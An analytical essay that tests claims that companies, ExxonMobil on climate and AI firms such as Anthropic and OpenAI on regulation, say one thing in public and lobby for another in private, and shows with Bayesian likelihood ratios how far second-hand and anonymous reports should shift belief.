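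The researchers recorded whether each document accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. Among documents that took a position, 80 percent of the internal ones and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed ones accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on how the researchers treated old ones. They excused doubts that the planet was warming in documents written by 1990, and doubts that humans were causing it in those written by 1995, because the UN's climate panel first concluded in those years that each was true. Without that allowance, only 17 percent of the internal documents simply accept human-caused warming, while 61 percent mix acceptance with doubt. A typical 1982 Exxon briefing said there was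 no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, but gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. The advertorials mostly passed on only the doubts, which is misleading even if the scientists' doubts were real.

Timing is a bigger problem for using the study as proof of a gap between private and public statements. The advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, but most of the internal documents are older. Supran and Oreskes noted in a 2020 addendum that, of the 20 internal documents with a position, only 4 were from those years.

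The best evidence from the same years is the contradiction between the company's scientific papers and its advertorials, all of which were public. The papers had a median of 21 citations, while the advertorials reached millions of readers. One of the best-known examples of corporate double-talk was therefore partly visible without a leak, although Supran and Oreskes needed the Harvard and MIT libraries to collect the papers.

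In 1995 Mobil helped write an internal primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group, that rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil wrote in an advertorial that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in warming. These two documents are better evidence of a gap than the percentages are, because the same company was addressing the same question only two years apart.

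ExxonMobil has a fair point when it says it never hid its research, and Supran and Oreskes agree that it contributed to climate science. But they accuse it of misleading the public about what that science showed.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later checked the company's own forecasts. According to the conference abstract by Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023), most of the forecasts accurately predicted the warming that followed, and they were at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. This makes it harder to argue that the company's scientists were only guessing, though even accurate forecasts could have carried wide uncertainty at the time.

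### ExxonMobil's reply about sampling

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, answered the 2017 study in the journal that published it. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports his complaint that Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had "cherry-picked" the advertorials. He also said the researchers had looked at less than 3 percent of those available.

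The objection based on the percentage is weak. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, pointed out that no more than 4 percent of the companies' advertorials in the newspaper took any position on climate change. The objection that Greenpeace collected the advertisements is stronger, because a hostile collector might leave out those that accepted the science.

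In an addendum, the researchers tested this by searching the newspaper's archive, where they found 1,448 advertisements. In this set, 72 percent of the advertisements from 1989 to 2004 expressed doubt about human-caused warming, compared with 81 percent in the first sample, and 21 percent accepted it, compared with 12 percent. Across all years, 51 percent expressed doubt and 38 percent accepted it, though nearly all the later acceptances were implicit, in advertisements about cutting emissions. Swarup was right that the first sample was skewed, but correcting it did not change the conclusion. Nobody can run the same check on the internal documents without access to the company's full files.

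Swarup's other main objection was that the study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's science, and two separate companies can disagree without either being two-faced. Supran and Oreskes replied with a 1983 Mobil report that described possible warming of 3 to 6°F and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They also found advertorials from after the 1999 merger that cast doubt on the science, including one from 2000 that called climate models unreliable. This evidence mostly answers the objection, but the pre-merger percentages still combine two companies.

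ExxonMobil hired the academic whose critical review Swarup cited, and a Rockefeller fund that supports climate work helped pay for the 2017 study. Readers can check the documents themselves, so these financial ties matter less here than they would for an anonymous account.

### A lobbyist and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax resembles the AI cases more closely, because it concerns a policy the company said it wanted. In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior director in the company's Washington office, over Zoom. According to Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, McCoy told them that "the cynical side of me" says the company more or less knows no lawmaker will propose a carbon tax, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". When a reporter asked whether the company had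 calculated that the tax would never happen, he agreed.

Channel 4 News in Britain broadcast the recording on June 30. Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, condemned the remarks, apologized for them and said they "in no way represent the company's position". McCoy apologized too, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021).

Many people took the recording as proof that the company's support was fake. In a letter to McCoy, the House Oversight Committee (2021) said he had described that support as "a mere publicity stunt". But Axios also quotes a passage that the main Unearthed story leaves out: "Put forth a bill and we'll show you that we'll support that bill". McCoy said ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax it didn't expect to pass and found that support useful, but he never said it had lobbied against one. The company itself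 told Unearthed that there was "not broad support for a tax", which implies the same forecast. So on the test of substance, the recording doesn't show a gap on the carbon tax.

The recording does show how a company can benefit from publicly supporting a rule it never has to follow, but ExxonMobil's public record is better evidence of this. Rex Tillerson, then its chief executive, endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, when the incoming Obama administration wanted a stricter system of tradable emission permits. By 2013 Congress had defeated the permit system, and Tillerson said he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". He may have had other reasons, such as the gains from technology he mentioned. But a company that supports a policy only while a stricter one is being considered probably cares more about stopping the stricter one.

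McCoy's account of the 2021 infrastructure bill is closer to evidence of a gap. He said he spoke to Senator Joe Manchin's office every week, and that if the bill stuck to "roads and bridges", its cost could fall from $2 trillion to $800 billion and "the negative stuff" would come out. As an example of what didn't belong in a highway bill, he gave emission cuts at refineries. ExxonMobil replied that its lobbying was about taxes and that it had made that position public. Both accounts could be partly true, because a smaller bill would need smaller tax increases, and McCoy said one tax provision would cost ExxonMobil close to a billion dollars. Settling the question would require knowing what the company sent to Manchin's office.

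McCoy knew more about some of the things he described than others. He had been an ExxonMobil lobbyist only since 2014, according to the House committee, so his admission that the company had joined "shadow groups" to oppose early climate efforts was mostly second-hand. He also thought he was talking to recruiters, so he may have had a reason to exaggerate his influence. But he had no obvious reason to invent cynical claims about his own employer. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the full video and an unedited transcript. Whatever their motives, the request was reasonable, because one sentence about supporting a bill changes what the carbon-tax remarks show.

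### Companies and the groups they fund

*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, examined whether large US companies commonly get others to argue for them, as happened with the "shadow groups". It matched donations from corporate foundations with the comments that companies and non-profits filed on proposed federal rules over more than a decade.

Non-profits became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company's foundation gave them money. Their comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented too, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

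The timing makes it less likely that companies were simply giving to groups that had always agreed with them, though a company may still have donated just as a shared concern became urgent. Both sets of comments were public, but officials often couldn't see the donations. The study is therefore evidence that companies use surrogates, but it doesn't show that they contradict their own public positions.

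The study is useful here mainly because the researchers didn't start from a scandal. But it measures an average tendency across many donations, so it can't show what share of companies say one thing in public and another in private.

Coleman's comparison of what oil companies told regulators and investors has the same advantage. Researchers could apply it to a whole industry, including companies nobody suspects.

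### Why famous cases overstate the rate

The tobacco and oil cases can make gaps look more common than they are, because courts and reporters didn't choose these companies at random. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious gap. People open the records of 10 of those 20 because of signs of trouble, but they open the records of only 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 companies with open records, 10 have a gap, or 71 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

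Let s be the chance that someone opens the records of a company with a gap, and t the chance for a company without one. The true odds of a gap are the odds among the opened cases multiplied by t/s. If nine in ten opened cases show a gap, the true rate depends on how strongly gaps attract investigators:

| How much likelier a company with a gap is to have its records opened | True rate of gaps |
|---|---|
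| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 47% |
| 30 times | 23% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The nine-in-ten figure is also invented, and the real one is hard to find because a lawsuit that turns up dull files rarely becomes famous. Selection can affect the documents as well as the companies. Supran and Oreskes say the internal documents they studied included the ones that had led to the allegations against ExxonMobil.

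Opened records could also understate the problem if many companies avoid disclosure. A company that hides a gap well may never be sued, and one that fears what its files contain can settle before a court opens them.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes list others that knew about global warming early, including the main US oil trade association by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Ford and General Motors by the 1970s. To show a gap in any of these cases, one would also need evidence that the company or association denied in public what it had accepted in private.

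### A starting estimate for AI companies

Unlike tobacco and oil companies, AI companies publicly warn about the dangers of their own products. These warnings make regulation more likely, whereas tobacco companies denied a danger to avoid regulation. An internal memo showing that an AI company's scientists were frightened would therefore mostly confirm what the company had said. A memo would reveal a gap between the company's public and private views of the danger if it described the warnings as exaggerated, or showed that a particular model was more dangerous than the company had admitted.

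ExxonMobil after 2009 is the closer parallel because, like several AI companies, it publicly supported an ambitious policy that had little chance of becoming law soon. Public support for a policy is most informative when the policy might pass. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while the governor still had to decide whether to sign it, which counts in its favor. OpenAI's last-minute request to strengthen that law is less informative.

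Outsiders have been able to read only two of AI companies' private lobbying texts. OpenAI's white paper on the EU's AI Act didn't establish a gap between the company's public and private positions, but Anthropic's leaked draft bill did on three points. Two texts are far too few to calculate a rate from, and the leaked draft made news partly because it was weaker than people expected.

The starting estimate should therefore be wide and depend on the exact claim. The ranges below are judgments based on these cases. They apply to a large AI company with a specific public position, before any reports about its private lobbying.

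| Claim | Starting estimate |
|---|---|
| Over a year, it privately asks for a materially weaker rule than it publicly supports on at least one bill | 50–90% |
| It does so on a particular major bill | 15–50% |
| It privately tries to defeat a particular bill that it has publicly endorsed | 2–10% |

The first range is high because a company that lobbies on many bills has many chances to contradict itself, including by accident. The range for a particular bill starts at 15 percent because the incentives are real and Anthropic's draft shows that even a company with detailed public proposals can ask for less. It stops at 50 percent because the cases that suggest a higher rate are heavily selected, and because companies often oppose bills openly. The last range is low because none of the cases here shows a company secretly fighting a bill it had endorsed by name, and because such a contradiction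 would be embarrassing and easy to report.

The estimates should be lower for a company whose public position is vague.

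## How second-hand accounts of lobbying go wrong

Most claims about what a company asks for in private pass through several people before the public hears them, and any of them can change a claim without lying.

### From the meeting to the reader

Suppose a lobbyist for Halden, the invented company, meets a Senate aide in May to discuss a bill that would require audits every six months. The table follows a remark the lobbyist makes in that meeting until someone publishes it in August.

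| Step | The claim at this point | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Said | Halden can't accept audits every six months but would accept one a year | Nothing yet |
| Heard | Halden can't accept the audit clause | The counteroffer |
| Remembered | Halden is against audits | The particular clause |
| Passed on to a friend | Halden fights safety rules in private | The subject |
| Published | People in Washington say Halden is against regulation in private | The bill, the month, and the fact that "people" means one aide |

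Each version of the account is a tolerable summary of the one before it, but the last describes the company as opposing regulation, even though its lobbyist had offered to accept an annual audit.

Courts are wary of hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it asserts is true, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. In *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974), the law professor Laurence Tribe sorted the dangers into four: ambiguity, insincerity, faulty memory and faulty perception. Ambiguous or insincere words can mislead a listener about what the speaker believes, and even if she understands the belief correctly, it may be false because the speaker saw badly or remembers badly.

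The lobbyist's sincerity matters less than one might expect. If Halden's lobbyist asks Congress to delete a clause, Halden has asked for that, whatever the lobbyist thinks of the clause. An aide's testimony about hearing the request wouldn't even be hearsay if the court only wanted to know whether the lobbyist made it. The account can go wrong when the aide gives it, and again whenever someone repeats it.

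Officials misread companies when they hear what they expect to hear. European Commission officials left their first meeting with OpenAI thinking that it feared "overregulation". They may have been right, but they inferred this from the meeting and OpenAI did not request it.

People can remember a company's position but forget when the company held it. During the summer of 2024, Anthropic first sought amendments to California's SB 1047, then mildly approved of the revised bill. An official who recalled that autumn that "Anthropic had problems with SB 1047" would have described its July position accurately but given a misleading impression of where it stood by late August.

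When unnamed sources say a bill will move soon, it is hard to tell whether they are hopeful or insincere. On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might be introduced as early as the next week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The first sources may have believed what they said, but people who want a bill to pass also gain by making it look imminent, because that puts pressure on anyone still undecided.

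Ambiguity probably does the most damage to claims about lobbying, since "support", "oppose" and "regulation" can each describe a dozen different positions.

### The forum comment of 2024

In 2024, during an online discussion of one of Anthropic's letters on SB 1047, a commenter wrote that "a few DC and EU people" had described Anthropic and other companies as "more unequivocally antiregulation than their public statements would suggest". The commenter had asked these people to go on the record about what Anthropic said and at which meeting, and was willing to leave their names out, but they declined.

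The comment doesn't specify a bill, request, meeting or date, or identify the other companies. "A few people" could mean three officials who each met Anthropic separately, or three colleagues who heard about the same meeting. They could be legislative staff, campaigners or lobbyists for a rival, and the comment doesn't show that any of them attended a meeting with Anthropic.

Washington and Brussels have different laws and officials, so the commenter was probably hearing about more than one conversation. That makes it less likely that the whole claim comes from a single misunderstanding.

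The word "unequivocally" makes the comment hard to use as proof of a gap. It could mean only that Anthropic makes the same objections more bluntly to an aide than in a public letter, which would be a difference in tone. The comment would be much more serious if the sources meant that Anthropic asked for weaker rules than it publicly supported, but it doesn't include enough detail to tell which they meant.

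The commenter admitted that they had tried and failed to get the claim on the record, and they described their view that Anthropic's advocacy was bad, and worse in private, as a belief. They also pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the company's founders, already opposed strong regulation publicly, so the letter on SB 1047 was no betrayal. This shrinks the alleged gap, because an official learns very little from hearing in a meeting what a company's leaders already say openly.

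One reply asked for more detail. Another person said they had heard similar things, and added that Anthropic used its standing as a "safety" company to put undue pressure on other groups that care about safety. This second account adds little confirmation, because it leaves out the same details as the first and the two people may have been talking to the same sources.

The comment is honest and gives reasonable cause to look further. Citing it as a finding that Anthropic lobbied against its public position would be a mistake, because the commenter did not claim to have established that.

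### Accounts with more to check

WIRED reported in 2026 that Anthropic was lobbying against Illinois's SB 3444, an OpenAI-backed bill that would have limited AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic confirmed that it opposed the bill, so readers don't need to rely on an unnamed source for the company's position. They might still have to rely on one for details such as what Anthropic told particular legislators.

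The case also shows why accounts of lobbying should name the bill. "Anthropic is lobbying against an AI bill in Illinois" would suggest hostility to regulation, when the company was opposing a shield for its own industry. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois audit bill, SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes SB 315 as not particularly burdensome, partly because both companies were willing to endorse it.

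Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, had a more damaging story about the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Punchbowl's sources said the senators had nearly agreed on a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

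The request for mandatory disclosure would have added a duty, while the objection would have reduced the government's power to intervene. Summarizing this as "Anthropic blocked a safety bill" leaves out the first request, and summarizing it as "Anthropic fought for transparency" leaves out the second.

It is also unclear what Anthropic objected to. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. An "ongoing" power to seek one could mean a power with no expiry date, a power to seek orders that last indefinitely, or a power to step in at any time after a model's release. In October Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company's aim was "for Commerce to be able to ask a federal court to block a model" with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, as quoted in thezvi. He wanted an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. So Anthropic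 accepts some injunctions, but whether that conflicts with the objection in Punchbowl's story depends on the meaning of "ongoing", a word that had passed from a source to Punchbowl to Newsquawk.

Newsquawk's item has no date, but the headlines listed with it are from late October 2026. Klobuchar had said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*), but by late September the talks had stalled. Newsquawk doesn't say whether the disagreement with Anthropic caused the stall or came after it. Other possible causes in September included disputes over the bill's reach and President Trump's suggestion that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Blaming Anthropic for the stall would therefore go further than the story does.

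Newsquawk, which writes for financial traders, also added a paragraph with its own interpretation of the news. It described a single company "negotiating directly against the draft" and compared this with earlier cases in which large firms had shaped technology laws by withholding support. The comparison is Newsquawk's opinion and may be fair, but a hurried reader could easily credit it to Punchbowl's sources. The item includes no response from Anthropic.

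### A long accusation, claim by claim

In late 2025 a critic published a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. Its evidence ranges from published letters to rumor, so its claims are better judged one at a time.

The best parts of the critic's account are based on documents. The critic quotes Anthropic's letter asking that SB 1047 focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding what precautions they should take. The letter also asked that California's attorney general be able to sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. Anyone can check these requests in the letter. The critic counts nine requests and judges that legislators fully met five, partly met three and refused one. That count makes Anthropic's lukewarm final verdict look less generous, though calling a request "partly" met takes some judgment.

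The critic also claims that Anthropic tried to kill the bill. The public evidence is that Anthropic proposed amendments touching the subjects of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee a chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and away from approaches that couldn't adapt quickly enough. The amendments don't establish why Anthropic proposed them. In its last letter, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which fits poorly with the critic's claim. The critic attributes the letter to pressure from Anthropic's own staff, but the post cites no named witness for this.

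On Europe, the critic reports that policymakers and people at nonprofits heard Anthropic's representatives argue in private against making companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which are plans for adding safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic had published its own. The representatives' talking points were supposedly identical to OpenAI's. This account is better than the 2024 comment because it specifies what Anthropic opposed. It still doesn't give a date or identify a meeting, and a company can oppose a legal requirement while adopting such a plan voluntarily. The critic's better evidence of inconsistency is Amodei's public statement to the Senate in July 2023 that laws should require testing and auditing during training.

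The critic also writes that in May 2025 someone raised a concern with members of Anthropic's board that the company planned to work with rivals to "weaken or kill" the EU's code of practice for advanced AI. This claim is easy to misread. If true, it shows that somebody was worried enough to tell the board, but it doesn't establish that the plan existed. Anthropic later signed the code, which is some evidence that it didn't want to kill it, though it could have tried to weaken the code before signing.

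The weakest claim concerns a US rule on exporting AI chips. According to the critic, Anthropic supported the rule because it would keep OpenAI from getting Saudi investment, and only pretended that safety was the reason. The critic calls this speculative and admits to not having confirmed it with multiple independent sources. The critic deserves credit for saying so, but people who repeat the story will probably leave that caveat out. Even several independent sources could agree about Anthropic's motive and still all be guessing.

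The critic doesn't name the sources of most of the new information, to protect them. The critic has seen supporting documents in some cases, but the post doesn't always show which claims they support.

One allegation appears to contradict a news report. The critic writes that in December 2024 Clark pushed Representative Jay Obernolte to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Five months later, Albergotti reported that Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a ban on such laws. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and both could be accurate. Clark might have wanted strong federal laws to replace state ones, whereas the 2025 ban included no federal rules. Cimino says that has been Anthropic's position since 2024. The critic doesn't say what Clark told Obernolte the federal law should contain, which one would need to know to test Cimino's explanation.

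### What Amodei told Moskovitz and Gwern

Even named people who spoke directly with the same executive can come away with different ideas of what he meant. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, talked to Amodei and came away believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

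In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its peers on most of the common tests. People who had heard Moskovitz's version accused the company of breaking a promise. Some employees replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment, and that this was only something it was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier.

In Gwern's account, Anthropic could train the best model in the world as long as it didn't release it, while Moskovitz's account seems to rule that out. It's also unclear whether Gwern thought he was hearing a commitment or just a description of current strategy.

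A participant in the later argument listed possible explanations for the mismatch. The listeners may have heard more than Amodei meant, or he may have put it badly. He may have meant it and later changed his mind, chosen loose words to reassure an investor without promising anything, lied, or been fooling himself. Tribe's scheme covers most of these, because they involve a listener's perception, an ambiguous phrase or an insincere speaker. But if Amodei changed his mind, the listeners' accounts could be completely accurate even though the company later acted differently.

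More than one person got a similar impression, so a single listener's mistake is unlikely to explain it. But Amodei could have used the same loose phrase with all of them, and the accounts aren't fully independent. Gwern described his conversation more than a year after it happened, and only once Moskovitz's account was public. He wrote that he had come away with "the same impression everyone else seems to have", so other people's descriptions may have influenced his memory. As he noted, Anthropic's first two Claude models fit the policy he remembered, but a company that was simply behind its rivals would also have released weaker models.

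Amodei probably said something that sounded like restraint about releases, but it is much less certain that he promised it. An official who hears a lobbyist for half an hour, among many other meetings, usually has a weaker basis than this for saying what the company committed to.

### Insiders said to be more frightened than their companies

Some second-hand claims suggest instead that companies understate their fear. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in 2025 that many people at the big AI companies were playing down the risk in public. Gold reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

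Coxon put his name to his claim and had worked among the people he described, so others can question him and compare his account with those of his former colleagues. But his sentence lacks much of the same detail as the 2024 comment, including which people he meant and how many. "Could" might mean a 1 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. A reader who dismisses the comment for lack of detail should be just as cautious with Coxon's figure of speech about a whole industry.

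AI company leaders also keep less of their alarm private than they did when Hinton spoke. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Amodei said the same day that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Common Dreams quotes him as saying he still believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

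The executives still differ somewhat from the people Coxon described, but the two views aren't necessarily contradictory. Someone can think that AI might kill everyone and also that careful work can prevent it. A company would be hiding its alarm if its leaders privately thought a disaster was likely whatever they did, but neither Coxon's sentence nor Hinton's remark includes that claim.

Journalists changed Coxon's story as they passed it on. Gold wrote that his warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and separately that an "in-the-works" bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was gathering support. In a summary for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, LaCasse (2026) wrote that Gold's sources said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Gold's story doesn't contain that claim, and the resignation can't have prompted the plan for the bill, which Klobuchar had announced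 weeks earlier, on July 30. The mistake is small and probably innocent. Readers can catch it only because both articles and Klobuchar's remark are public, so they couldn't catch a similar mistake in an aide's remark that reached a forum through two private conversations.

### Why sources stay anonymous and what they want

The people who declined to go on the record in 2024 may have had ordinary reasons. Few people attend a lobbying meeting, so its date and subject can be enough to identify a source. An aide may not have permission to discuss unfinished bills. The Texas Tribune (2025), covering a fight in Congress over state AI laws, said it had granted people anonymity "to discuss internal deliberations". Officials also need companies to keep talking to them, and nonprofit staff may depend on the same companies for information or invitations. If Anthropic does press other safety groups, as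 the reply to the forum comment alleged, those groups' staff would have another reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company. Neel Nanda, a researcher who signed one with Anthropic, confirmed that it explicitly forbade him to mention it. In 2024, after OpenAI's agreements had become public and OpenAI had backed away from them, an Anthropic co-founder said that his company was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. These agreements make it harder to draw conclusions from former employees' silence before then.

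A source's refusal to be named is only weak evidence against a claim, and it isn't evidence for the claim either. Someone with a true story that was dangerous to tell would refuse, but so would someone who had exaggerated and didn't want to defend it.

A source's motives vary with their job. A Senate aide whose bill has stalled would rather blame a company than the senator. An advocate who wants stricter laws gains if Anthropic looks two-faced, because embarrassment might push the company to offer more. The critic who wrote the long post openly hoped it would lead staff to pressure the company. A rival's lobbyist may enjoy damaging a company that has made safety its selling point, and a company's friends may leak flattering stories about how hard it fights for regulation. The favorable report that Anthropic lobbied against preemption deserves the same questions about motive as the damaging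 ones.

A motive doesn't make a story false, but it does make it more important to know what kind of person is talking. Reuters handled this fairly well in a story about the Senate talks, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It attributed the proposal that companies show they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to "a Senate aide and a lobbyist", and said it couldn't immediately determine what would count as "reasonable". The story would have been more useful if Reuters had also said whom the lobbyist represented, since a lobbyist for OpenAI and one for a consumer group might describe the same clause very differently.

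Vague anonymous claims are also unfair to the company. Anthropic could answer Punchbowl's sources by explaining what it disliked about the injunction power. It can do little more than deny a claim that it is "antiregulation" in private, and readers would expect a denial whether or not the claim was true. When Politico's three unnamed sources described Anthropic's draft bill in October, the company could confirm the draft and defend it, because there was a text to discuss.

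### When one source looks like several

A reader can easily mistake several articles on one event for independent confirmations. In June 2025, Punchbowl reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had signed a letter asking Thune to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* repeated the story, credited Punchbowl, and added that Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed the letter too. A reader who saw both articles had still heard from only one set of sources.

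The Texas Tribune did its own reporting, citing three people for Blackburn's letter and two for Hawley's signature, and acknowledged that Punchbowl had the story first. Its sources add evidence, though some of them may also have spoken to Punchbowl. Claims within one story can also have different levels of support. The Tribune's two sources and Punchbowl's report both support Hawley's signature, while only Punchbowl's report supports Paul's.

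One wire story can also be mistaken for several. Deccan Chronicle and Ya Libnan both ran the Reuters account of the Senate talks, under different headlines. The number of sources in that account is unclear. Reuters cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist for the safety duty, and "another lobbyist and a Senate aide" for the override of state laws, so it relied on two lobbyists and either one or two aides.

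Ya Libnan's headline also referred to making companies "commit to preventing catastrophe", while the article described a duty to take reasonable precautions. A company might object to guaranteeing that no catastrophe will happen but accept a duty to take reasonable precautions, so someone who had read only the headline could misjudge what its lobbyists were fighting.

The claim that AI companies oppose regulation more in private than in public has the same problem. The 2024 commenter heard it from a few people in Washington and Brussels, and a person who replied had heard something similar. The critic's post adds European policymakers and nonprofit staff as sources. It also quotes a news story in which "multiple sources present in or familiar with such conversations" said that companies preferred permissive or voluntary rules when they met congressional offices. That description covers both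 witnesses and people who only heard about the meetings.

An account attributed to multiple sources could come from a dozen people who watched different lobbyists make similar requests, which would make the pattern hard to explain away. It could also come from four or five people who work on the same issue, know each other and have been comparing notes. Journalists and commentators could help readers tell the difference, without exposing anyone, by saying how many of their sources attended a meeting, whether it was the same meeting, and whether any of them had already spoken to the others.

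## How far an unverified report should move a belief

A reader who can't check a rumor about a company's lobbying still has to decide how far to believe it. She can use probability theory to work out how much to change her mind, though not whether the rumor is true. To do this, she first has to judge how likely she would be to hear such a rumor if it were true and how likely if it were false.

### Bayes' rule in odds

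The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A claim with a 50 percent chance of being true has odds of 1, one with a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80), and one with a 75 percent chance has odds of 3. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give a probability of 3/4.

By Bayes' rule, a reader who gets new evidence should multiply her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

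new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

P stands for probability and the upright bar means "if".

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Halden, the invented company, is privately asking for a weaker audit rule than it publicly supports. She then learns that Halden has hired a lobbying firm known for fighting audits. She guesses that 30 percent of companies with such a gap between their public and private positions would hire the firm, and 10 percent of companies without one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and her probability from 20 to 43 percent. She should now think a gap is much more likely than she did before, but still less likely than not.

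When the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change. Fuggetta, in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*, calls such evidence neutral. The fact that Halden employs 12 lobbyists is neutral if consistent companies of its size also employ 12, even though it may sound damning.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services weigh what people tell them, gives examples of analysts neglecting each. Some believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq without asking how plausible the story was to begin with. In 1973, Israeli intelligence kept to its earlier view and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

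### A remark and a report of the remark

Let H be the claim that Halden privately asks for materially weaker rules than it publicly supports. Let E be the event that its lobbyist attacked the audit bill in a meeting with a Senate aide. Suppose P(E|H) is 0.7 and P(E|not H) is 0.2. The second number isn't zero because a consistent company's lobbyist might also attack the bill, perhaps over a clause the company has already criticized in public. A reader who heard the attack in the meeting would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

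Most readers hear only what the aide tells them, so they need two more numbers. The hit rate, h, is the chance that the aide reports an attack if there was one. The false-report rate, f, is the chance that he reports an attack if there wasn't. Researchers call this kind of reasoning cascaded inference, because the listener has to get from the report to the remark before she can get from the remark to the claim. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* studied it as a problem that judges and juries face. David Schum, who built a general theory of evidence, used likelihood ratios to work out how much different kinds of testimony should count, as Schum (2013) describes. For a report of a single event, the ratio is

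[h·P(E|H) + f·(1 − P(E|H))] / [h·P(E|not H) + f·(1 − P(E|not H))]

The top line adds the probabilities of the two ways a report could reach the reader if Halden has a gap. Either the lobbyist attacked the bill and the aide passed it on, or he didn't and the aide said he had. The bottom line does the same assuming Halden has no gap.

Suppose h is 0.8 and f is 0.2. If Halden has a gap, the chance of a report is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. If it has no gap, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, and half of those reports would be false. The ratio of the two chances is 0.62/0.32, or 1.94.

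If a friend of the aide repeats the story, with the same hit rate and false-report rate as the aide, we can redo the calculation with 0.62 and 0.32 in place of 0.7 and 0.2. This gives 0.572 and 0.392, so the ratio falls to 1.46.

| What the reader has | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| She hears the remark herself | 3.50 | 78% |
| The aide's report | 1.94 | 66% |
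| A report of the aide's report | 1.46 | 59% |
| One more retelling | 1.25 | 56% |

*From Unreliable Sources* handles such chains more simply, by multiplying the reliability of each link. If one person passes on 50 percent of the information and the next passes on 90 percent of what they received, 45 percent gets through. Similarly, a gap here makes the remark 50 percentage points more likely, and each retelling keeps six-tenths of the remaining difference (0.8 minus 0.2), leaving 30 points after the aide and 18 after his friend.

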